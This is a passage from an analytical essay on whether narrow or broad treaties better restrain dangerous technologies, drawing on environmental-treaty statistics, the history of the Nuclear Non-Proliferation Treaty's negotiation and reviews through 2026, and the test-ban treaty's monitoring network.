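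Restraint by states that faced little superpower pressure fits the treaty's own mechanisms better than it fits a cartel, provided those states had some interest in a weapon. If they had none, their restraint is only another selection effect. Israel and Pakistan don't fit a simple cartel explanation well, because the United States came to tolerate both programmes while the two governments were useful to it in other ways. Coe and Vaynman can reply that enforcement requires sacrifices that great powers don't always make.

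The two accounts imply different outcomes when Washington and Moscow stop cooperating. If great-power collusion is the main reason countries hold back, more of them should start programmes, even if the treaty keeps all its members. If information and domestic politics are the main reasons, the treaty should remain more effective.

Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't favour a small-group agreement as clearly as the word "cartel" suggests. If the great powers have the capacity to coerce five states and ten want the weapon, they have some chance of containing its spread. If 40 want it, they have very little. Broad voluntary compliance leaves few enough states for the great powers to coerce, so what the treaty offers ordinary members may matter a great deal. Under the theory, those members have to accept the bargain even if they didn't write it.

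### Do demanding environmental treaties attract fewer members?

There are far more environmental treaties than arms control treaties, so researchers can compare many designs. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the supposed conflict between depth and participation on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They counted the countries that had ratified each one by 2006, from 1 to 180, and controlled for its subject and how long it had been open.

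The table gives their main estimates, each compared with treaties that lack the feature. The last column follows from the standard errors they report.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
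| Assistance open to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

Numerical targets seem to deter some countries from ratifying, as the trade-off predicts, but this result may be fragile because an earlier version of the analysis found only a small and statistically insignificant effect. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, though the intervals are wide enough that they could reduce ratifications by about a fifth. Bernauer and colleagues also accept that many of these provisions may be largely nominal, in which case countries would have no reason to fear them.

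The analysis records whether a treaty has a numerical target, not whether the target is hard to meet. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 counts as demanding because it set emission limits and had a body to enforce them. But the limits applied only to certain industrialised countries, so most of the 109 countries that had ratified it by the end of the study did not have to cut emissions. The protocol illustrates Gilligan's argument that a treaty can be both broad and deep when its members take on different duties, more than it shows that countries are willing to accept hard limits.

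Assistance for developing countries has by far the largest estimated effect, multiplying ratifications by about seven and a half. Part of this association probably arises because negotiators who need poor countries to join have good reason to promise them money. Even so, the effect was larger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if money and technical help persuade them to join. This finding is useful to wealthy states that want more countries to join a treaty, though it is easier to get a country to ratify through assistance than to change its behaviour.

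Bernauer and colleagues also tested whether countries are more likely to join treaties that make decisions unanimously, and found no significant effect in their sample. A consensus rule may still be necessary to keep a particular great power involved.

The model's predictions for individual treaties are sometimes far off. It predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109, and 56 for the main convention on pollution from ships, which had 26.

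A more basic limitation is that the sample contains only treaties that governments concluded. If a demanding draft collapsed in negotiation, or diplomats weakened it until everyone could accept it, the data don't show how much its original demands deterred countries. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this and think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries. To correct for it, they would need a separate outside cause for each of eight design features, which they consider impossible to find.

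*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* notes that the few tests comparing different agreements have found little support for a trade-off between strong provisions and broad membership. This is encouraging for advocates of broad participation, but it shows only that finished treaties with stronger provisions don't consistently have fewer members. Bernauer and colleagues measured ratifications, so their study cannot show whether treaties with more members reduced pollution more.

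### Which treaties achieve their aims?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed quantitative research on the effects of treaties. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies, of which 82 reported enough detail to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview in Nautilus with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers.

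Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. A statistically insignificant average doesn't mean that every treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to demonstrate a benefit.

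The researchers put results as different as trade flows and torture on a common scale by converting them to Z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. If a treaty cuts pollution by 1 per cent and the standard error is 0.25 points, Z is 4. If another cuts it by 20 per cent with a standard error of 10 points, Z is only 2. Z-statistics can help researchers judge whether treaties have effects in the intended direction, but they don't measure how many weapons or tonnes of pollution a treaty prevented.

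Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. This fits the view of Downs and colleagues that serious treaties need penalties. But states may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, which could explain part of the association.

The review also found that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that when many countries must agree by consensus, they gradually weaken the text to accommodate one another. Poirier wrote in *Nautilus* that the better-performing treaties were those negotiated by fewer than about five countries. He also offered other explanations, including that such countries may already be like-minded. If so, the small forum may reflect easy agreement and contribute little to the treaty's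 success.

This is the most direct statistical evidence for small-group bargaining. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already proposed comparing laws that bind a few countries with laws that bind nearly 200. But Poirier and Hoffman call the relationship between forum size and effect only "suggestive", and the subject of a treaty may account for some of it. The trade record also complicates the case for small groups, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade grew from 23 countries to more than 120 by the time the World Trade Organization replaced it.

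The review excluded bilateral treaties, including the main American–Soviet and American–Russian agreements on nuclear arsenals. Its small forums therefore do not include cases of two states bargaining over their own weapons. A two-party treaty on frontier AI would also fall outside the review's comparison.

Treaties had their largest measured effects when countries signed them. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties entered into force. He and his colleagues infer that negotiation and publicity may change behaviour more than legal obligation does. If they are right, including many states in the talks might help even if some never ratify. But governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, which would also make the signing date look important.

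The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Almost every country ratified it, most within a few years, so researchers had few non-members to compare with members. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the monitors behind the human rights ratings used in such studies had become stricter over time, so the same conduct earned a worse rating. If so, some of the apparent harm after ratification reflects closer scrutiny rather than worse behaviour.

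### Joining, breadth and authorship

Researchers need different comparisons to measure the effects of joining a treaty, of having many members, and of letting states that lack a technology help write the rules.

The effect of joining a treaty is the difference between what a member does and what the same state would have done outside it. Fuhrmann and Lupu study this effect for the NPT, as do Simmons and von Stein for the IMF's rules. Joining can have a favourable effect even if the total number of members makes no difference.

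Measuring the effect of broad participation requires comparing the same treaty with few members and with many. In the 100-state example, this would mean removing the 90 states that never wanted the weapon and seeing whether the number of programmes rose. If it stayed the same, those 90 members contributed nothing to restraint, however good their own record. If it rose, their participation mattered, perhaps because they had been paying for inspections or helping to isolate violators. No study described here makes this comparison for a dangerous technology.

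Researchers cannot separate the effect of additional members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from the effects of everything else that changed, because there is only one such treaty. The treaty needed 43 ratifications to take effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Over the same period, the Cold War ended, inspectors gained new powers and export controls became stricter.

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019) comes closer to measuring a treaty's effect on the whole world. It found no evidence that global cigarette consumption fell faster after governments adopted the convention in 2003. Because the study compares the world before and after adoption, its result includes any influence the convention had on countries that had not joined. It doesn't show whether a treaty with fewer members would have done better or worse.

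Some research assumes that broad participation helps instead of estimating its effect. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, which models environmental agreements, scores membership by the members' share of the world economy and assumes that a higher score adds to a treaty's capacity. The biodiversity convention scores only 0.714 out of 1 because the United States has not ratified it, although nearly every other state has. This weighting is sensible when economic size tracks the ability to help or harm. But because the model assumes that membership adds capacity, it cannot be evidence that more members make a treaty work better.

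Researchers have done the least statistical work on authorship, meaning which states shaped a treaty's text. Hoffman and colleagues' result on forum size concerns only how many states negotiated, and Bernauer and colleagues coded finished treaties without recording who proposed each clause. There are too few global weapons treaties to test statistically whether clauses won by states without the weapons changed the behavior of states that had them, so most of the evidence on authorship has to come from negotiating records and government archives.

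## The archival record of nuclear non-proliferation

Ireland is the usual example of a small state that shaped the rules on nuclear weapons, and its diplomats left good records of how they worked. In September 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a practical first step while disarmament talks were deadlocked. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons then, though France was close to acquiring them. Aiken feared that a small state or a revolutionary group with a single weapon could set off a world war.

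### The Irish resolutions

Aiken's first proposal, in October 1958, was that for as long as nuclear tests were suspended, states with nuclear weapons would promise not to supply them to others, and states without them would promise not to make them. A summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive notes that this bargain later became part of the NPT.

American diplomats opposed Aiken at first, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Washington wanted to reassure its NATO allies by giving them a role in handling nuclear weapons, and his proposal threatened those plans. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which acknowledged that more nuclear states would endanger peace and make disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 states abstained, including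 the Western allies.

The Assembly adopted full Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960. The Soviet bloc abstained on the first and the United States on the second, because each side disliked what the wording implied for NATO. Aiken also faced criticism at home, where opposition politicians argued that a tiny country with no nuclear industry should leave the subject to the great powers. In January 1961 Seán MacEntee, the deputy prime minister, objected that the plan would limit national sovereignty and make states unequal. Several governments later made the same objections to the treaty.

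In the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll explains that Washington became willing to overrule its allies only after John F. Kennedy took office in 1961. The Irish made this easier by writing a text that avoided the question of nuclear sharing. They considered co-sponsoring a Swedish proposal but expected NATO members to resist it. They also arranged for the Assembly to approve their text by acclamation, which got around French objections. The day after the vote, the Irish delegate Seán Ronan described these manoeuvres in a confidential report to Dublin, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961).

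Resolution 1665 called for an international agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and other states would not acquire them. Unlike the earlier versions, it did not describe these promises as temporary or voluntary. It passed unanimously because it did not settle the hardest question, which was how far the United States could share nuclear weapons with its allies, above all West Germany.

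### What Washington and Moscow settled between themselves

The Assembly sent the matter to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The two had created the committee by bilateral agreement, according to an official history released by the US State Department. It had five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called. France left its seat empty because President de Gaulle considered the committee a propaganda exercise. Ireland had no seat, and Aiken was content to let the nuclear powers work out the details.

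NATO's plans held up the talks for several years. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would rule out a proposed NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, because the fleet would give West Germans a role in handling nuclear weapons. The United States wanted to keep the option open. By late 1966 the United States had in effect dropped the proposal, and the Soviet Union had stopped insisting that American bombs be removed from allied countries, provided Americans controlled them. This compromise produced the treaty's central ban on transferring or acquiring nuclear weapons. The non-aligned members had pressed for a treaty without loopholes, but they did not negotiate the compromise.

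Inspections followed a similar course. *Current NPT Issues*, a secret memorandum by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, prepared the US secretary of state for talks with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in September 1967. It explains that a Soviet negotiator had offered his American counterpart a compromise on inspections, and that Washington was pressing its allies for their views. The difficulty was that Euratom, the western European nuclear body, had its own inspectors. Its members did not want to replace them with officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and West German industry feared commercial spying. The final text lets states negotiate with the IAEA as a group, so Euratom kept its inspectors. Rich states without nuclear weapons therefore influenced this part of the treaty, but largely to protect their own industries from intrusive checks.

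### What the other states added

The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had eight articles, and the January 1968 draft had eleven. A delegate quoted in the records of the ENDC (1968) called the new draft longer "to good effect". Most of the additions came from proposals Mexico had made in September. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of declassified American documents, Burr (2018) traces the disarmament article to other states' fear of being "frozen indefinitely into second class status". The superpowers supported the Mexican proposals because they needed those states to join.

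The wording of the disarmament article changed considerably during the negotiations. Mexico's version obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on ending tests and weapons production and on eliminating their stockpiles. The superpowers kept the duty to negotiate in good faith but removed the list of measures and extended the duty to every member of the treaty. Sweden then proposed stronger language. Its representative, Alva Myrdal, said in the ENDC that she had heard no objection to Sweden's first set of amendments, which also covered a test ban and regular review conferences. The final Article VI requires negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It would probably not exist in this form without Mexico and Sweden, but the superpowers had removed the measures that would have made their violations easy to show.

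| Subject | Main advocates | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring or acquiring weapons | United States and Soviet Union | A full ban, with no mention of American bombs stationed in allied countries |
| Peaceful uses | Mexico and other developing countries | A right to nuclear energy and a duty to help poorer members develop it |
| Disarmament | Mexico, Sweden, India | A duty to negotiate, with no deadline |
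| Regional nuclear-free zones | Mexico | An explicit right to create them |
| Reviews | Sweden | A conference after five years, and more if a majority asks |
| Duration | Italy and West Germany | 25 years, then a majority decision on extension |
| Protection from nuclear attack | India, Egypt, Nigeria | Nothing |

The gap in the last row was serious for India, whose rival China had tested a bomb in 1964. India wanted credible security guarantees and real limits on existing arsenals, and it objected to a ban on nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation. The superpowers refused to allow such explosions because the same device could serve as a weapon. The additions that attracted many other states did not win over India, one of the states most able to build a bomb, and it stayed outside the treaty.

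The eight non-aligned states might have gained more by bargaining together, but they disagreed about whether to. At one of their private meetings, recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Mexico suggested that they work out a common position. Egypt's delegate replied that they were an informal gathering rather than a bloc and should not produce a joint paper. Each government therefore made its own case to two co-chairmen who had already agreed on most of the text.

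States from both alliances, as well as non-aligned states, commented on the January 1968 draft. An official history released by the US State Department lists amendments from Brazil, Britain, Egypt, Italy, Nigeria, Romania and Sweden, and memoranda from Spain and West Germany. *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009) recounts that the superpowers accepted further changes at the General Assembly that spring to satisfy states without nuclear weapons. The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

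### Latin America writes its own treaty

Latin American states finished a treaty while the superpowers were still negotiating. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had shown that a great power could bring nuclear danger to the region by stationing missiles there. Five presidents called for a nuclear-free zone the following year, and Mexico led the talks. Governments adopted the treaty unanimously in Mexico City on 12 February 1967 (ENDC, 1967), and Mexico submitted it to the Geneva committee. The treaty is named after Tlatelolco, the district where states signed it.

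Members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco may not test, make, acquire or station nuclear weapons, and they must accept IAEA inspections. The ban on stationing is stricter than the NPT, which allows American bombs in Europe. Under a separate protocol, nuclear powers agree to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five recognised nuclear powers had ratified it by 1979. States without nuclear weapons thus obtained a legal promise through their own regional treaty that India and others could not get into the NPT.

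The nuclear powers gave up fairly little by making this promise, because they had little need to keep weapons in Latin America or use them there. A similar treaty for central Europe would have disrupted NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Tlatelolco also had limited effect on Argentina and Brazil, the two countries in the region best able to build a bomb. Both developed secret enrichment programmes, and the treaty did not fully bind either of them until 1994. By then civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries and had set up mutual inspections. The treaty gave them an existing commitment to join, but the change in their domestic politics seems to have mattered more.

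### Would there have been a treaty without Ireland?

Both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for reasons of their own. American law had restricted the transfer of nuclear weapons and secrets since 1946. In August 1957, a year before Aiken's speech, the Western powers proposed that states should neither transfer nuclear weapons nor accept them, with an exception for self-defence. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and in 1959 it broke a promise to give China a sample weapon. China's nuclear test in 1964 alarmed both superpowers.

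The timing also counts against a strong claim for Ireland. For three years Aiken could not find a text that both superpowers would support, and he succeeded only after a new American president took office. O'Driscoll credits him with originating the idea of non-proliferation, but also with understanding that only the superpowers could turn it into a treaty. In 1968 Aiken opposed delay over details because he thought superpower agreement mattered most.

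Ireland's main contribution was to separate non-proliferation from other disarmament measures. The Western offer of 1957 was part of a disarmament package that the Soviet Union rejected, whereas the Irish resolutions let governments consider the spread of nuclear weapons on its own. They also gave the negotiators a unanimous request that neither bloc could dismiss as the other's propaganda. Without Ireland, the talks might have started later, or from a text that one superpower had written for its own advantage. McNamara adds that Aiken accepted that the nuclear powers needed legal recognition so that they would act as the treaty's guardians, and regards this as a major reason the treaty has lasted.

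Without Mexico, Sweden, Italy and the other non-nuclear states in the talks, the treaty would still have banned the spread of nuclear weapons, but it probably would not have included a disarmament article or a date on which members had to decide whether to continue it. The superpowers' opponents and critics later based their demands on these terms.

### Norwegian heavy water and a Canadian reactor

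Small and middle-sized states also helped other countries acquire the bomb. In 1959, the year of the first full Irish resolution, Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The heavy water came from a surplus that Britain had bought from Norway. Israel promised to use it peacefully, and Norway had the right to inspect it but did so only once, in 1961, before Israel's reactor at Dimona was running. France, which was then developing its own bomb, had supplied the reactor.

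Canada, which could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, gave India a research reactor in the 1950s as part of an aid programme. The United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor and described the test as peaceful. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India within two years.

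The two suppliers wanted exports, influence or credit for helping a poorer country. Neither wanted its customer to have a bomb, but both trusted promises that they barely checked. A state's decision not to have nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence of how carefully it will control what is needed to make them. The Netherlands is another example. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked there for a company involved in enriching uranium, and in 1975 he took home centrifuge designs that Pakistan used in its weapons programme.

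The NPT already required members to put certain nuclear exports under inspection, but India's test persuaded the main suppliers that they needed tighter rules. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France could take part although it did not join the NPT until 1992. In 1978 the group, by then fifteen states, published common export guidelines. It now has 48 members.

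This is good evidence for starting with a small group. The seven founders included the most important exporters, and they could agree on technical rules without having to persuade over a hundred potential buyers. In 1978 France cancelled the sale of a plutonium extraction plant to Pakistan, but the United States had also pressed France directly, so the group's own effect is hard to isolate. Many developing countries, which had no vote on the group's rules, considered it a cartel that restricted the peaceful technology the NPT had promised them.

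The rules also depended on the continued support of the group's strongest member. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group agreed that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear activities before receiving major exports. In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India from this rule, which existed largely because of India's 1974 nuclear test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to object. The group works by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the exemption, but they gave way after heavy American pressure.

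### The bargain of 1995

The 25-year limit that Italy and West Germany had wanted gave members without nuclear weapons a rare chance to bargain in 1995, when the parties had to decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) explains that the parties chose to combine this decision with the regular five-yearly review. By the institute's count, 175 of the 178 parties came to New York. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension, as did many non-aligned states. Others, including Indonesia and Nigeria, preferred fixed periods because these would let members demand progress on disarmament each time a period ended.

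South Africa had more authority on this question than most states because it had secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Nelson Mandela's government supported an indefinite extension but proposed pairing it with disarmament principles and stronger reviews. This offered hesitant states a compromise and weakened the non-aligned states that favoured fixed periods, which could no longer claim to speak for the whole movement. The conference adopted the extension without a vote, along with developed versions of South Africa's two ideas. It also passed a resolution, important to the Arab states, on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

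Indefinite extension required a simple majority of the parties, which was 90, and Canada had already collected more than a hundred signatures in favour. South Africa and the other states that wanted conditions could therefore offer only a decision by consensus, which would give the permanent treaty more authority than a divided vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers made commitments about their future behaviour. China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the conference ended, and France announced in June that it would resume testing.

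Members without nuclear weapons gave up their best recurring opportunity to bargain, and in return they received promises they could not enforce. It is less clear that extending the treaty for fixed periods would have served them better. The nuclear powers might not have believed a threat to refuse renewal, because refusing would have freed those members' own neighbours to build nuclear weapons.

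### The New Agenda states

Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden founded the New Agenda Coalition in 1998 to press the nuclear powers to act on disarmament. Slovenia soon left, and Sweden followed in 2013. The members came from different regional and political groupings, which made it harder for the nuclear powers to dismiss the coalition as speaking for one bloc.

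The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against the New Agenda Coalition's first General Assembly resolution. At the 2000 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the coalition negotiated directly with all five recognised nuclear powers, and they accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The conference also agreed on thirteen practical steps. This is a better example of influence over a text than the 1961 resolution, because the earlier vote shows the opposition and the new wording went further than Article VI of the treaty. But the next American administration disowned several of the steps, and in 2005 the United States refused to reaffirm the package.

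The review conferences have a mixed record. Members agreed on an assessment of the treaty in 1975, 1985 and 2000. In 1995 and 2010 they agreed on decisions or plans for the future, but not on a full review. The other six conferences produced neither. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* describes the 1995 conference as adopting a final declaration, but the agreement that year concerned the treaty's extension and the accompanying documents.

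### The failure of 2026

The most recent conference ended on 22 May 2026. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who chaired it, did not put the final draft to the members because he knew they would not all accept it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle was a sentence about Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball anonymously that the United States had insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the statement and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

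Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that single regional disputes also sank the conferences of 2015 (over the Middle East zone) and 2022 (over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation), and concludes that the reviews should not focus on regional issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also describes the reviews as a poor place to settle current crises, but argues that agreement on Iran would probably not have been enough for the 2026 conference to succeed. Russia also opposed text on North Korea, for example, and Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement to improve the reviews.

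The drafts show that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, even as they quarrelled about testing, arms control and one another's arsenals. An early draft called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, which had expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes that this call had disappeared by the end. Only a request for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks remained.

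States without nuclear weapons wanted different things. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe how a passage on nuclear sharing shrank to a vague acknowledgement and then disappeared. Less than two months before the conference, France had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners, and several western European governments defended such arrangements in New York. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea fought unsuccessfully to keep the language on North Korea.

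The wider membership won one argument. The United States tried to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests from the draft, but the large majority in favour of the treaty kept it in. The final draft would also have scheduled discussions of the nuclear powers' reports on their own disarmament and, as Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. But the conference did not adopt the draft, so none of these passages took effect. Ireland complained on behalf of the New Agenda states that many countries without nuclear weapons had been flexible and that the nuclear powers should have been more flexible.

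The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but members have always relied on consensus. A vote could have produced a stronger text on disarmament, but the nuclear powers would probably have ignored it. In 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union had poor relations and arsenals close to their largest, yet they worked together for an agreed document and the conference succeeded. Their willingness to cooperate seems to have mattered more than the number of countries attending.

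### Why members stay despite the broken bargain

The treaty's early supporters considered wide membership essential. The *NPT Briefing Book 2019*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes how they first concentrated on American allies, especially West Germany and Japan. By 1977 both had joined, along with Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, which people had also considered likely to build a bomb. Supporters then turned to the many non-aligned states in Latin America, Africa and elsewhere. Bringing in the first group did more to prevent weapons programmes, while bringing in the second helped make possession look abnormal. Each state's binding promise also gave other states firmer grounds for acting against it if it broke that promise.

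In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Doyle (2026), an Irish diplomat, writes in *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the number would surely be far higher without the treaty. Statistical work on ratification moderately supports his view, but American alliances and pressure also kept several capable states from building a bomb.

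The disarmament promise has fared much worse. Wan (2026) observes in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that reductions in the world's stockpile have stalled over the past decade and that some nuclear powers are enlarging their arsenals while disclosing less about them. Yet no state has left the treaty since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If members had joined mainly in exchange for disarmament, we would expect more of them to have left by now.

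States without nuclear weapons stay in the treaty partly because it is also a bargain among themselves. Japan is safer if South Korea has no bomb, and Brazil is safer if Argentina has none, whatever happens to American and Russian warheads. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* describes this as a collective-security logic, though it also treats the expectation of disarmament as part of the deal. The benefit of a neighbour's restraint also weakens these states' position against the nuclear powers, who know that few non-nuclear members would gain by leaving.

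Members of the NPT can express discontent without leaving it. After discovering Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA introduced a voluntary agreement in 1997 that gives its inspectors more information and access. Brazil has declined to join, and its 2008 defence strategy made any further restrictions conditional on the nuclear powers' progress in disarmament. For similar reasons, some states created a separate treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Wan worries that the NPT could gradually become irrelevant while keeping nearly all its members.

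## The nuclear test ban and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons

When states without nuclear weapons negotiated the NPT, they failed to get a commitment to end nuclear tests into its disarmament article, but they obtained a separate Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. In 2017 most of the world's states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although every nuclear-armed state took no part in the talks. The test ban cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including every state that then had nuclear weapons or might soon have acquired them. The prohibition treaty needed 50 ratifications, which could come from any states.

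| | Test ban | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications required | 44 named states | Any 50 states |
| Parties in 2026 | 179 | 75 |
| Nuclear-armed parties | Britain and France | None |
| In force | No | Since January 2021 |
| Means of checking | A global monitoring network | Existing IAEA inspections, with a body to verify disarmament left for later |

### Forty-four keys to one lock

At the 1995 NPT conference, the nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban by the end of 1996. This was one of the few dated promises that other states obtained in return for extending the NPT indefinitely. The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that now has 65 members and works by consensus. In August 1996 India blocked the text because it wanted a timetable for disarmament and objected to a clause that kept the treaty from taking effect until India ratified it.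 Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

The 44 states in the clause had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the conference's work. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test. Their demand gave each of the 44 a veto. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th party in July 2026, but its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect because it is not one of the 44.

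The nine states' decisions affect one another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Many diplomats expect China to wait for the United States, and Pakistan to wait for India. Russia justified its withdrawal as matching the US position. A change in that position could therefore bring in several other states or drive more of them away.

If the negotiators had required ratification by any 60 states, the test ban treaty would have taken effect in the early 2000s. Its members could then have demanded inspections of one another, though not of the United States, China or India. But Britain and Russia, two of the nuclear-armed states that did ratify, might not have done so if the treaty had left India free to test.

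### Turning geography into verification

The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities in 89 countries. Sixteen are laboratories and the rest are stations of four kinds.

| Method | Planned stations | What the instruments pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in rock |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
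| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean |

Seismic stations locate an explosion by comparing arrival times. If the first waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and reach station A ten seconds before station B, the explosion was about 80 kilometres closer to A than to B, which places it on a curve on the map. A third station adds a second curve, and the explosion lies where the two cross. If all three stations are on the same side of the explosion, the curves cross at a narrow angle and a small timing error can shift the estimate by many kilometres. Analysts therefore want stations on every side, including in countries that have never considered building nuclear weapons.

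The mixture of seismic waves can also distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake occurs when two blocks of rock slip past each other. Seismic data alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive gases such as xenon-133, which can leak from an underground test and drift with the wind. Half of the xenon-133 decays about every five days, so only about an eighth is left after fifteen, and a station far from the wind's path may find nothing. Sound carries so well in the deep ocean that eleven stations are enough to monitor it, but they have to be on remote islands and coasts. Palau and Cabo Verde, which have no other role in nuclear strategy, both host stations that detect infrasound in the atmosphere.

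North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, far below that of the Hiroshima bomb. The test ban's monitoring network was only partly built, but more than twenty of its seismic stations registered the explosion, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon that probably came from it. Ninety-four seismic stations registered the third test, in 2013.

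The United States has its own sensors and sampling aircraft and would have known about North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 without the test ban treaty's monitoring network. The network matters more to governments that would otherwise have to trust the American account. It gives every signatory the same data, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss a finding as American propaganda. However, the data did not stop North Korea, which kept testing despite UN sanctions.

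Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban organisation, told Chernenko in an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*) that the network was more than 90 per cent complete. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities. The last was certified in December 2023, a few weeks after Russia revoked its ratification, and all 32 still operate. The network therefore depends on nuclear-armed states, as well as smaller ones, for territory. It also depends on nuclear-armed states for money, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) warns that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

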